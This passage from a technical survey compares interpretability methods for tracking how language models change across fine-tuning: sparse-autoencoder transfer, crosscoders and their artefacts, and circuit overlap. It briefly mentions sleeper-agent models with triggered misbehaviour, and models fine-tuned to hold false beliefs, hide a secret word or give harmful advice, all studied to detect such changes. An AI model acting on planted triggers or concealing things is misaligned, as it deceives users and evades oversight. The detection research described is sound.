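An early test of this kind was *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024). In several model families, up to Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary recovered about as much of the chat model's loss as a dictionary trained on the chat model. The exceptions were tokens with unusually large activations, such as the first token of a text. In Mistral-7B, training the base dictionary on 5 million more tokens fixed this problem, compared with the 800 million tokens used to train it originally.

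For Gemma v1 2B, the base dictionary clearly failed on the chat model, recovering only 25% of its loss, while the chat model's own dictionary recovered 99%. The base dictionary's squared error was about 16 times the variance of the activations, and it averaged 219 active features per token, compared with 39 on the base model. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the base and chat weights.

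A dictionary can recover most of the loss and still reconstruct activations poorly. In another pair of models, the base dictionary recovered 97.6% of the chat model's loss, more than the 95.8% for the chat model's own dictionary, but it explained only 59% of the variance, compared with 76%. Recovered loss is measured against replacing the whole layer with zeros, which damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. Even with 97.6% recovered, the loss rose from 2.99 to 3.23.

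In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the text. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text, still on the base model, raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added only another 2–3%, so most of the increase came from the kind of text rather than from post-training. Unexplained variance hardly rose for the Qwen2.5 dictionaries, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

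Results can also vary with layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares dictionaries on the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words. Dictionaries trained on the base model and on the instruction-tuned model work almost equally well, except at the deepest of the six layers tested.

These tests don't require a translation between the two checkpoints, because the later checkpoint inherits its coordinates from the earlier one. Transferring a dictionary between models of different sizes does require a translation. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used a linear map plus a shift. The transferred dictionaries did better than random ones but clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the target model.

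### Feature drift

One explanation for successful transfer is that base and chat activations are simply alike. Galichin and colleagues argue that this is incomplete. They ran both models on identical web text and kept only the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of the total. They then computed two ratios:

explained ratio = ‖chat activation − its reconstruction‖² / ‖chat activation − base activation‖²

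intersection ratio = features active in both models / features active in either.

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each SAE keeps 100 features per token, the two models shared between 18 and 67 active features. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones.

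The explained ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the choice of tokens makes a low value likely. If two vectors have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least 19% of either one's squared length. A reconstruction with a squared error of 10% of that squared length will then score below 0.53.

A good reconstruction also doesn't rule out new features. With 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, a dictionary can often approximate a new direction by combining existing ones. The low intersection ratio is consistent with old features firing in new contexts, but also with a mixture of old features approximating a new one. Causal evidence strengthens the case for reuse. Galichin and colleagues find that base features which become active on harmful requests after chat training help determine whether the model refuses.

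A fixed dictionary can also track individual features. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) runs one SAE on every checkpoint of a reinforcement learning run and defines the drift of feature j as

Δⱼ = āⱼ(T) − āⱼ(0),

where āⱼ(t) is the feature's average activity over the examples at step t, and T is the last step. The method also records how often each feature fires and whether its average activity rises and falls with the reward. Averages can miss a complete change of role. If a feature fires on one half of the examples before training and equally strongly on the other half afterwards, its drift is zero. And if each checkpoint writes its own answers, some of the drift will come from differences in the text.

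*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and measures drift throughout training, both in the raw activations and in the feature activities of a fixed sparse autoencoder (SAE). Because the SAE does not change, any change in the feature activities must reflect a real change in the model, as the paper argues. However, the size of the change can be misleading, because a tiny movement in the activations can push many weak features across the SAE's cut-off for counting as active. Adding random noise of the same size as the activation drift to the base activations would show how much divergence to expect from the cut-off alone.

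### Matching two separately trained dictionaries

Post-training may create features that the base dictionary lacks, so another approach is to train a new dictionary on the later checkpoint and match its features to those in the base dictionary. Two features can count as a match if their directions have high cosine similarity or if they are active on the same tokens. Matching by direction relies on the coordinates that the later checkpoint inherits from the base model, whereas matching by co-activation would still work if training had rotated the whole space, but depends on the choice of text.

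Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour lets several features claim the same partner. An assignment step prevents this by choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find exactly. Suppose features a₁ and a₂ have these cosines with b₁ and b₂:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose features a₁ and a₂ come from one dictionary and b₁ and b₂ from another. Pairing the most similar features first matches a₁ with b₁ at a similarity of 0.9, which leaves a₂ and b₂ at 0.1. Choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity instead matches a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, both at 0.8. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, the first method matches 50% of the features and the second matches 100%.

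Some similarity between features arises by chance. For a random direction in d dimensions, the highest cosine similarity with any of M other random directions is about √(2 ln M / d). With 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, that is about 0.10. A match of 0.3 would be far above chance, although projecting one direction onto the other would keep only 9% of its squared length.

The larger problem is that two dictionaries can disagree even when the model is the same, because reconstruction and sparsity don't determine a unique set of features. One SAE may learn one feature for punctuation, while another trained from a different random seed learns separate features for commas and full stops. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares SAEs trained with different seeds against random dictionaries. In runs with limited computation, the reconstruction error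 could appear to have converged while the similarity of the feature directions was still within 1.5% of the random value. If the random value is about 0.10 and unmatched features have that similarity, at most about 0.2% of features could have had a match of 0.9 or better. Longer training should produce more agreement, but good reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee any.

A common way to reduce this problem is to start each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's, so that feature 500 in one naturally corresponds to feature 500 in the next. Retraining still moves the features, however. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, isolates this effect by retraining the base SAE with the same recipe on the unchanged base model, 12 times for most layers. Its central point is that raw movement between checkpoints overstates the change in the model,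 because some of it comes from retraining.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) follows a continual series of SAEs through pretraining. Feature directions kept moving after their meanings had formed, and settled only late in training. If that is right, matching by direction will miss some features whose meaning has not changed. But findings like this are complicated by the fact that any series of retrained SAEs would show some movement even if the model did not change.

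Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, describe a more controlled version called stage-wise diffing. They continue training one dictionary on the new data, on the fine-tuned model, or on both, and track how each feature changes in each case. A feature that changes only when the model does is more likely to reflect fine-tuning than the new data. They tested the method on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, and isolated features linked to the planted behaviours. The method requires both checkpoints and the data used to train them.

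### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning one dictionary from both checkpoints at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this use of it in 2024. The two models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations, h^base and h^chat, into a single activity for each feature:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ^base · h^base + eⱼ^chat · h^chat + bⱼ).

The decoder has a separate direction for each model:

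ĥ^base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ^base + b^base

ĥ^chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ^chat + b^chat.

In the original design, training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus the penalty

μ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖).

If a feature is useful for reconstructing only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

Δⱼ = ½ · (1 + (‖dⱼ^chat‖ − ‖dⱼ^base‖) / max(‖dⱼ^chat‖, ‖dⱼ^base‖)).

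A Δ of 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues call features from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, those from 0 to 0.1 base-only and those from 0.9 to 1 chat-only. Δ compares only lengths, so a shared feature can have very different directions in the two models. A chat-only feature can also have a nonzero direction in the base model, because Δ reaches 0.9 when the chat direction is five times as long as the base direction.

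### Two ways to invent a chat-only feature

If a feature exists only in the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. The converse does not always hold, as Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can shrink the base direction to zero even when the base model has the feature.

Complete shrinkage happens when a feature is present in both models but is weaker in the base model, and the sparsity penalty shrinks its base direction to zero. Suppose the feature contributes 1 unit to the chat activations and 0.4 to the base activations, and the penalty is 1 per unit of length. If a is the length of the chat direction, training minimises (1 − a)² + a, which gives a = 0.5. If b is the length of the base direction, training minimises (0.4 − b)² + b, and the best non-negative value is b = 0. The penalty therefore raises the relative norm from 0.8 to 1, which makes the feature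 look entirely new. The base model's share of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

An ordinary SAE trained on the two concatenated activation vectors would be less prone to this. Its penalty would use √(‖d^base‖² + ‖d^chat‖²), which puts hardly any pressure on the shorter direction once it is small. The crosscoder's penalty uses the sum of the two norms, which keeps the same pressure on the shorter direction until it reaches zero. Researchers had regarded this constant pressure as an advantage because it separates the features neatly into groups.

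The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. For example, both models might represent apologies along the same direction, but each might also use it in a few contexts where the other doesn't. The clearest dictionary would have three features, one for the shared contexts and one for each model's own. The L1 crosscoder can do equally well with two, a chat-only feature that covers everything in the chat model and a base-only feature that covers everything in the base model. In the shared contexts, a single feature with activity α and a direction of length 1 in each model adds α(1 + 1) to the L1 penalty. Two separate features add α(1 + 0) + α(0 + 1), which is the same. The chat-only feature then seems new, although the base model represents most of it too.

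### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling (a latent is a dictionary feature). They take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the base activations:

β^base = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼ^chat − h^base(x)‖².

The same calculation on the chat activations gives β^chat, and the ratio of the two is ν = β^base / β^chat. In a simple case where the feature is either on or off, β is the strength of the concept in a model multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires. A ratio near 0 therefore means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

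Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and its reconstruction error shows which artefact is responsible. If the missing base contribution is in the error, the cause is complete shrinkage. If it is in the reconstruction, other base features already represent it, and the cause is latent decoupling.

They fix this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the nk largest values of fⱼ(‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖) and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on length, a short base direction no longer has to shrink to zero. Splitting a shared feature in two also becomes wasteful, because the pair uses two of the nk kept values where one would do.

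Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 features, about 100 of them active at a time. They then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a false feature is one that looks specific to the later model but has a latent-scaling ratio above 0.6.

| Later checkpoint | L1: specific features | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific features | BatchTopK: false |
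|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, further medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The L1 crosscoder performed worst where the two checkpoints were closest. When a model that could already reason was compared before and after reinforcement learning, 58 of the 59 features the crosscoder identified as new were false positives.

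Latent scaling relies on the same activations as the crosscoder, so Minder and colleagues also ran a causal test. They added features to Gemma's base activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK features by relative norm. Over the first nine scored tokens of each answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling identified the influential features, but relative norm did not.

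Many of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking about the model's feelings. About 40% fired mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's.

However, adding all the dictionary's features closed 78% of the gap on those early tokens but only 59% over whole answers, where the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. A list of changed features may therefore miss half of the important changes.

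BatchTopK is also biased, in favor of features that the two models share. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so it is selected over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own quota of active features, but this brought back latent decoupling. The zeros in the last two rows of the table therefore don't prove that training added nothing.

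### SFT and reinforcement learning through a crosscoder

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest crosscoder comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B separately with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT examples were correct solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model, while the reinforcement learning reward depended only on the final answer. They later repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

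They trained crosscoders on each model's middle layer and used a simpler relative norm:

NRN = ‖d^tuned‖₁ / (‖d^base‖₁ + ‖d^tuned‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of a vector's absolute entries. Most features had a value near 0.5 after either kind of training, so both left most features shared. But SFT produced a long tail of features above 0.8, some close to 1, and another group near 0 that seemed to belong only to the base model. Reinforcement learning produced few extreme values. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same contrast. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT creates many specialised features and discards old ones, while reinforcement learning largely preserves the base model's representations.

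They used the L1 version of the loss, with the sum of decoder norms in the penalty, and they report no latent-scaling test, so both artefacts could affect the scores in their tails. A score of 0.8 also only requires the tuned direction to be four times as long as the base direction, so even an accurate score in the tail may mean that training amplified an old feature.

The artefacts are less likely to explain why SFT has the longer tail, since the same loss function produced both tails. They might exaggerate the difference, because complete shrinkage makes a moderately strengthened feature look new, and SFT may have strengthened more existing features. Shi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for SFT, 50 times the 0.000001 they used for reinforcement learning. The safest reading is that their SFT runs changed the middle layer more than their reinforcement learning runs did. Testing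 whether SFT inherently creates more new features would require runs of similar strength and a crosscoder that passes the latent-scaling test.

Shi and colleagues also claim that features settle early in SFT but keep changing during reinforcement learning. For each kind of training, they trained a separate crosscoder on each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 features with the highest NRN. The lists overlapped heavily for SFT but hardly at all for reinforcement learning until near the end. However, they warn that features from independently trained crosscoders are not directly comparable. If few features stand out with reinforcement learning, the top 50 will be nearly tied, and small differences between crosscoders could reorder them.

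In another experiment, Shi and colleagues tried to explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved scores in science and common sense. They collected questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, then looked for features that were more active in the trained model across all five general benchmarks. They found 50 such features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the trained models miss 14% to 46% of the questions, and setting them to a high value in the base models made those models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly.

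The selection of questions makes these effects look larger than they are. The trained model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only move the scores in the predicted direction. On OpenBookQA, which offers four options, random guessing would give the base model 25%, while amplifying the features in Qwen2.5-7B gave 12.5%. The 56% on SciQ, a set of science questions, is harder to attribute to chance. Amplifying an equal number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain is specific to these features.

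### Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

The bias towards shared features becomes a serious problem when a training stage changes the model very little. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied ten models, each fine-tuned to have one known quirk, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word that the model hints at but won't say, or a tendency to give harmful advice. A rare feature of this kind contributes so little to the total reconstruction error that an ordinary crosscoder may never learn it.

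Kassem and colleagues keep BatchTopK but reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. They add a loss term for the difference between the two activation vectors:

L_Δ = ‖(h^tuned − h^base) − Σ fⱼ(dⱼ^tuned − dⱼ^base)‖²,

where the sum includes only the reserved features. Shared features can't help to explain the difference, so the reserved ones have to. Some of the training text consists of ordinary prompts with answers from either the base or the tuned model. Both models read every answer, which draws out differences that the prompts alone might not reveal.

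For each model, they took the three reserved features with the most extreme relative norms and tested whether adding or subtracting them changed the behaviour in question. At least one of the three did so in each of the ten models. An earlier design with dedicated shared features succeeded on six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the relative norms all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. Identical models have identical activations on the same text, though, so this is an easier test than comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on unremarkable data.

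Several of the features also worked when added to the base model. Adding the baking feature made the base model endorse a false claim it normally rejected, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model's later layers could therefore already respond to a direction that the crosscoder had classed as specific to fine-tuning, even if that direction was not part of the model's normal activity.

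### Same feature, different role

The toy network shows the limits of matching. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for each hidden coordinate and, for simplicity, its features can take negative values.

| Version | Base dictionary on the later checkpoint | Relative decoder norms in a crosscoder | Does the computation persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A: swap coordinates and readout | Each feature responds to the other input | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |
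| Change B: read the other coordinate | No change | 0.5 and 0.5 | No |
| Change C: enlarge the unread coordinate | The second feature is five times as active | 0.5 and 0.9 | Yes |

A fixed dictionary shows complete feature drift for change A, even though the network still computes the same thing. The crosscoder handles A better because it gives each feature a separate direction in each version. But it classifies the enlarged coordinate in change C as borderline specific to the later checkpoint, and it cannot detect change B.

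Real models also reuse directions in new contexts. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs often fired together, as latent decoupling would predict, but about 60% were active mainly in different contexts. Matching by direction would count such a pair as one preserved feature, while relative norm counts it as one feature lost and another gained. They acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned in post-training from an old one that now fires on other inputs.

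A feature can keep the same direction and fire on the same texts while its role in the network changes. A later attention head may start to use it, as the readout does in change B, or stop using it. The computation that produces the feature can also change. For example, a feature for false statements might depend on recalled facts in one checkpoint and on suspicious wording in the next. If both versions respond to the same test sentences, a dictionary trained at that layer will not distinguish them.

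## Comparing circuits found separately in each checkpoint

Researchers look for changes in how a model's components work together by finding the circuit for a task separately in the earlier and later checkpoints, then comparing the two circuits' components and connections.

### Activation patching

Most methods for finding circuits build on activation patching, which needs two prompts that differ only in the respect under study. For the indirect-object task, the clean prompt might be "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", which should be completed with "Rebecca". The corrupted prompt might replace the second "Mark" with "Anna". Neither of the first two names is then repeated, so the answer is unclear.

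The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. The clean prompt then goes through again, but with one component's output replaced by its value from the corrupted run, and the later layers compute as usual. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the component's importance as

S = Y(x, e(x′)) − Y(x, e(x)),

where x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted one, and e(·) is the component's activation on a prompt. Y measures the output, for example as the model's score for "Rebecca" minus its score for "Mark". A large fall means that the model needed what the component was carrying. Restoring a clean activation during the corrupted run instead tests whether the component is enough to bring the answer back.

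Researchers can also patch a single connection. In the usual graph, the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output from the residual stream. Patching an edge changes that output for only one of the later components that read it.

### Edge attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge. The models of 3 to 4 billion weights that Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) examined in *Rewired or Gated?* have 87,000 to 390,000 edges each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If e_clean and e_corr are the activations that pass along an edge in the two runs, and L is the output measure, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

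L(e_corr) − L(e_clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to that activation in the clean run. Two forward passes supply the activations for every edge, and one backward pass supplies the gradients.

The estimate treats the output as a straight-line function of the activation, so it fails where the output has levelled off. An attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token has a gradient close to zero, even if a large change to its input would matter a great deal. A variant called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) therefore averages the gradient over m points between the clean and corrupted states:

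S ≈ |(e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∇Lₖ|.

EAP-IG commonly evaluates gradients at five points, but its scores still only roughly approximate the effects of exact patching. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.545 between the two on a small graph of GPT-2 with 325 edges.

### From scores to a circuit

To cut out a circuit, the researcher ranks the edges by the size of their scores, keeps the top few per cent, and drops any edge that no longer connects to the input or the output. The model then runs with every discarded edge fixed at its corrupted value. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define the circuit's faithfulness as

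faithfulness = (C(x) − M(x′)) / (M(x) − M(x′)),

where C(x) is the circuit's output measure on the clean prompt, and M(x) and M(x′) are the full model's on the clean and corrupted prompts. A value of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the whole difference.

Whether two circuits look similar can depend on how many of their top edges are compared. Pandere and colleagues compared circuits in Qwen2.5-3B before and after instruction tuning. The Jaccard overlap was 0.67 for the top 10 edges, 0.39 for the top 50 and 0.35 for the top 1,000. They had fixed the cut-off at 50 in advance, which at least rules out choosing it to suit a conclusion.

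Ties between attention heads can also distort the measured overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared a dense transformer with one in which 75% of the weights were held at zero. The top ten attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties, and much less when tied heads were chosen at random. Suppose the same 20 heads tie for the ten places in both models. If the software takes the lowest-numbered heads, both models get the same ten and a Jaccard overlap of 1. If it chooses at random for each model, they share five heads on average, for an overlap of about 0.33.

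### Four comparisons and what they make of a change in strength

With a circuit from each checkpoint, there are four common comparisons:

- Node Jaccard is the Jaccard overlap between the two circuits' components.
- Edge Jaccard is the overlap between their connections.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the scores over all edges, so it needs no cut-off.
- Cross-evaluation keeps only the edges of one checkpoint's circuit in the other checkpoint, and measures faithfulness there. No weights move between the models.

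Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a circuit distance in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They sum the absolute change in score over all edges and scale the total to allow for differences between tasks.

An invented example shows how differently these measures treat a mechanism whose parts stay the same but change in strength. Five edges have scores of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the circuit keeps the top three. Assume the edges' effects are additive and the two strongest edges touch every component. Training either doubles every score or raises only the fourth, from 5 to 7.

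| Measure | Every score doubles | The fourth score rises to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Node Jaccard | 1 | 1 |
| Edge Jaccard | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.9 |
| Circuit distance, unscaled | 30 | 2 |
| Faithfulness of the old circuit in the new model | 80% | 75% |
| Faithfulness of the new circuit in the new model | 80% | 78% |

Among these measures, only circuit distance changes when every score is doubled. The small change halves the edge overlap, because an edge that was just below the cut-off displaces one that was just above it. Cross-evaluation gives a more sensible result, since the old circuit performs almost as well as the new one.

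In the toy network, circuits can reveal the change that comparisons of the hidden state did not show. Here the corrupted input differs from the clean one in both coordinates.

| Version | Path to the output | Edge Jaccard with the original | Does the computation persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x1 → h1 → y | | |
| Change A: swap coordinates and readout | x1 → h2 → y | 0 | Yes |
| Change B: read the other coordinate | x2 → h2 → y | 0 | No |
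| Change C: enlarge the unread coordinate | x1 → h1 → y | 1 | Yes |

The comparison detects B and correctly ignores C. It also reports a complete change for A, but a swap like that is unlikely between successive checkpoints because they share coordinates.

### Circuits during fine-tuning

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, deliberately chose tasks that the model was bad at to begin with. Earlier studies, including one of entity tracking, had looked at tasks the model could already do, and found that fine-tuning mostly strengthened the existing circuit. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with low-rank adapters on five kinds of mathematics problem, such as addition and number sequences. At the start and at each of ten later checkpoints, they extracted the top 5% of edges with EAP-IG. Their change rate is

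Δ = (1/n) Σ (number of parts that changed from checkpoint t to t + 1) / (number of parts in the first circuit),

computed once for nodes and once for edges. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, and both changed less as training went on. Most of the new nodes were in the middle and later layers. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly by rewiring.

Some of that gap comes from how the measure is defined, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. If a component has five edges and each has an independent 30% chance of dropping out, the component has only a 0.2% chance of dropping out. An edge near the cut-off can also leave and return repeatedly, and each move counts as a change. A practical test gives better evidence that the edge changes are meaningful. When Wang and colleagues gave larger adapters to the layers whose edges had changed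 most, accuracy was 2.46% higher on average than with ordinary adapters of similar total size.

Chen and colleagues tracked circuits during SFT of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and found far more change in attention than in MLPs, even on a task where the model started above 85% accuracy. They describe this as circuits migrating to new components. Circuit distance alone can't establish that, because it also rises when the old components get stronger. The distance is also a sum, and attention has many more parts to add up than the MLPs do. Rankings of attention edges were also less consistent across random subsets of the data, so some of the extra change may be noise.

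The clearest case of strengthening comes from Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task for up to 100 epochs and identified the circuit by hand at several points. After 3 epochs, the new circuit gave the right name a lead of 11.50 over the wrong one. The original circuit, run in the fine-tuned model, gave a lead 2.2 smaller, or about 81% of the new circuit's. After 100 epochs, the new circuit's lead was 26.65, and the original circuit accounted for more than 98% of it. The circuit's share of the model had meanwhile grown from 1.92% after one epoch to 2.68%, so node overlap would have suggested that the circuit was moving further from the original, even though cross-evaluation showed the difference shrinking.

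Reinforcement learning may strengthen connections more generally. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, used EAP on four pairs of models of about 7 billion weights and compared the distributions of scores without extracting a circuit. They report that after reinforcement learning, connections were stronger on average and importance was spread more evenly, but that DPO did not consistently have these effects. But on college mathematics, average strength in the DeepSeek model fell in three of their four settings. They also scored each model on its own answers, so both the text and the weights differed between models.

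### Circuits from one unchanged model

Judging these changes requires knowing how much circuits vary when the model stays the same. Méloux and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small and in Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version, on three standard tasks. For each, they drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and extracted a circuit from each. The average edge Jaccard between two circuits from the same model was 0.561, with a standard deviation of about 0.19.

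Two circuits of equal size with Jaccard overlap J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges. Two circuits extracted from the same unchanged model share about 72% of their edges (J ≈ 0.56). If circuits from two training stages have an overlap of 0.55, they share 71%, which is so close to 72% that it is not evidence that training changed the mechanism.

If both stages were tested on exactly the same prompts, an unchanged model would normally score 1, so 0.55 shows that the edge scores changed. But they changed no more than they would have with a fresh sample of prompts. A better test is to extract several circuits from each checkpoint and check whether circuits from different checkpoints overlap less than circuits from the same one. If overlap averaged 0.35 between checkpoints and 0.56 within them, training would be a plausible cause of the gap.

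Published overlaps between base and instruction-tuned models are often in this range. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it, reports 0.47 to 0.49. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of one task in a single model. Pandere and colleagues report 0.39 to 0.61 for the top 50 edges in three model families. They call the result for two of the families ambiguous, but given the noise floor, even that may overstate the evidence.

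High node overlap is also weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. Pandere and colleagues found overlaps of 0.60 to 0.82 between the important heads of the base and tuned models, while random sets of heads would rarely exceed 0.05. But Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits for entirely different tasks in the Gemma 2 models shared 0.62 to 1.00 of their components. The two studies extract circuits differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if some components matter for almost every task, the circuit for an unrelated task is a fairer baseline than a random set.

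Much of the noise comes from real differences between prompts. Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, even an edge's exact effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. EAP added error, and its estimates often varied by more than the average. Better estimates can remove only that error.

Wu and colleagues reduce it by weighting the gradients differently. EAP-IG gives every step between the corrupted and clean prompts the same weight. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved during that step:

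S = Σ ∇Lₖ · (eₖ₊₁ − eₖ).

Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 1 during the first of five steps and then stays there. If the gradient is 2 during the move and 0 afterwards, the output changes by 2. CEAP gives a score of 2, while EAP-IG gives (1/5) · 2 = 0.4. In tests on four models, CEAP circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more.

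They also found that prompt wording affects which circuit is found more than most studies assume. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. A comparison of checkpoints therefore needs to use identical templates for both. Putting only the later model's prompts into a chat format could create a difference that training did not cause.

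### Different circuits, one mechanism

A model can have several valid circuits for the same computation. If two routes carry the same information, a search can discard either, and a trivial difference may determine which one it keeps. More data would therefore not be enough to tell whether a difference between the circuits found in two checkpoints reflects a change in the model.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a copying task, in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. They varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using a search that removes edges when doing so barely affects the output. Circuits for rare and common words looked different, and the rare-word circuits were larger.

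The differences between the circuits had no detectable function. Edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare-word and common-word prompts also left the computation intact. To check that the tests could find a real difference, small transformers were trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests detected two mechanisms in these models.

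A change of vocabulary can alter the circuit found even when the weights and the computation stay the same, so a small weight update presumably can too, although the work showing this did not compare training stages. Cross-evaluation is a better guide than overlap, provided it keeps only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so almost any circuit might seem to transfer.

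### What the parts of a circuit do

Faithfulness measures only how well a circuit reproduces the behavior of its own model. Wang and colleagues extracted circuits that were more than 70% faithful both before fine-tuning, when the model got most answers wrong, and afterwards, when it got many more right. Even if both models were accurate, two faithful circuits could compute the answer differently. One checkpoint might work out 7 + 12 digit by digit while another recalls the sum, using the same heads and MLPs. The circuits might not show this difference, because they record which connections matter but not what passes along them.

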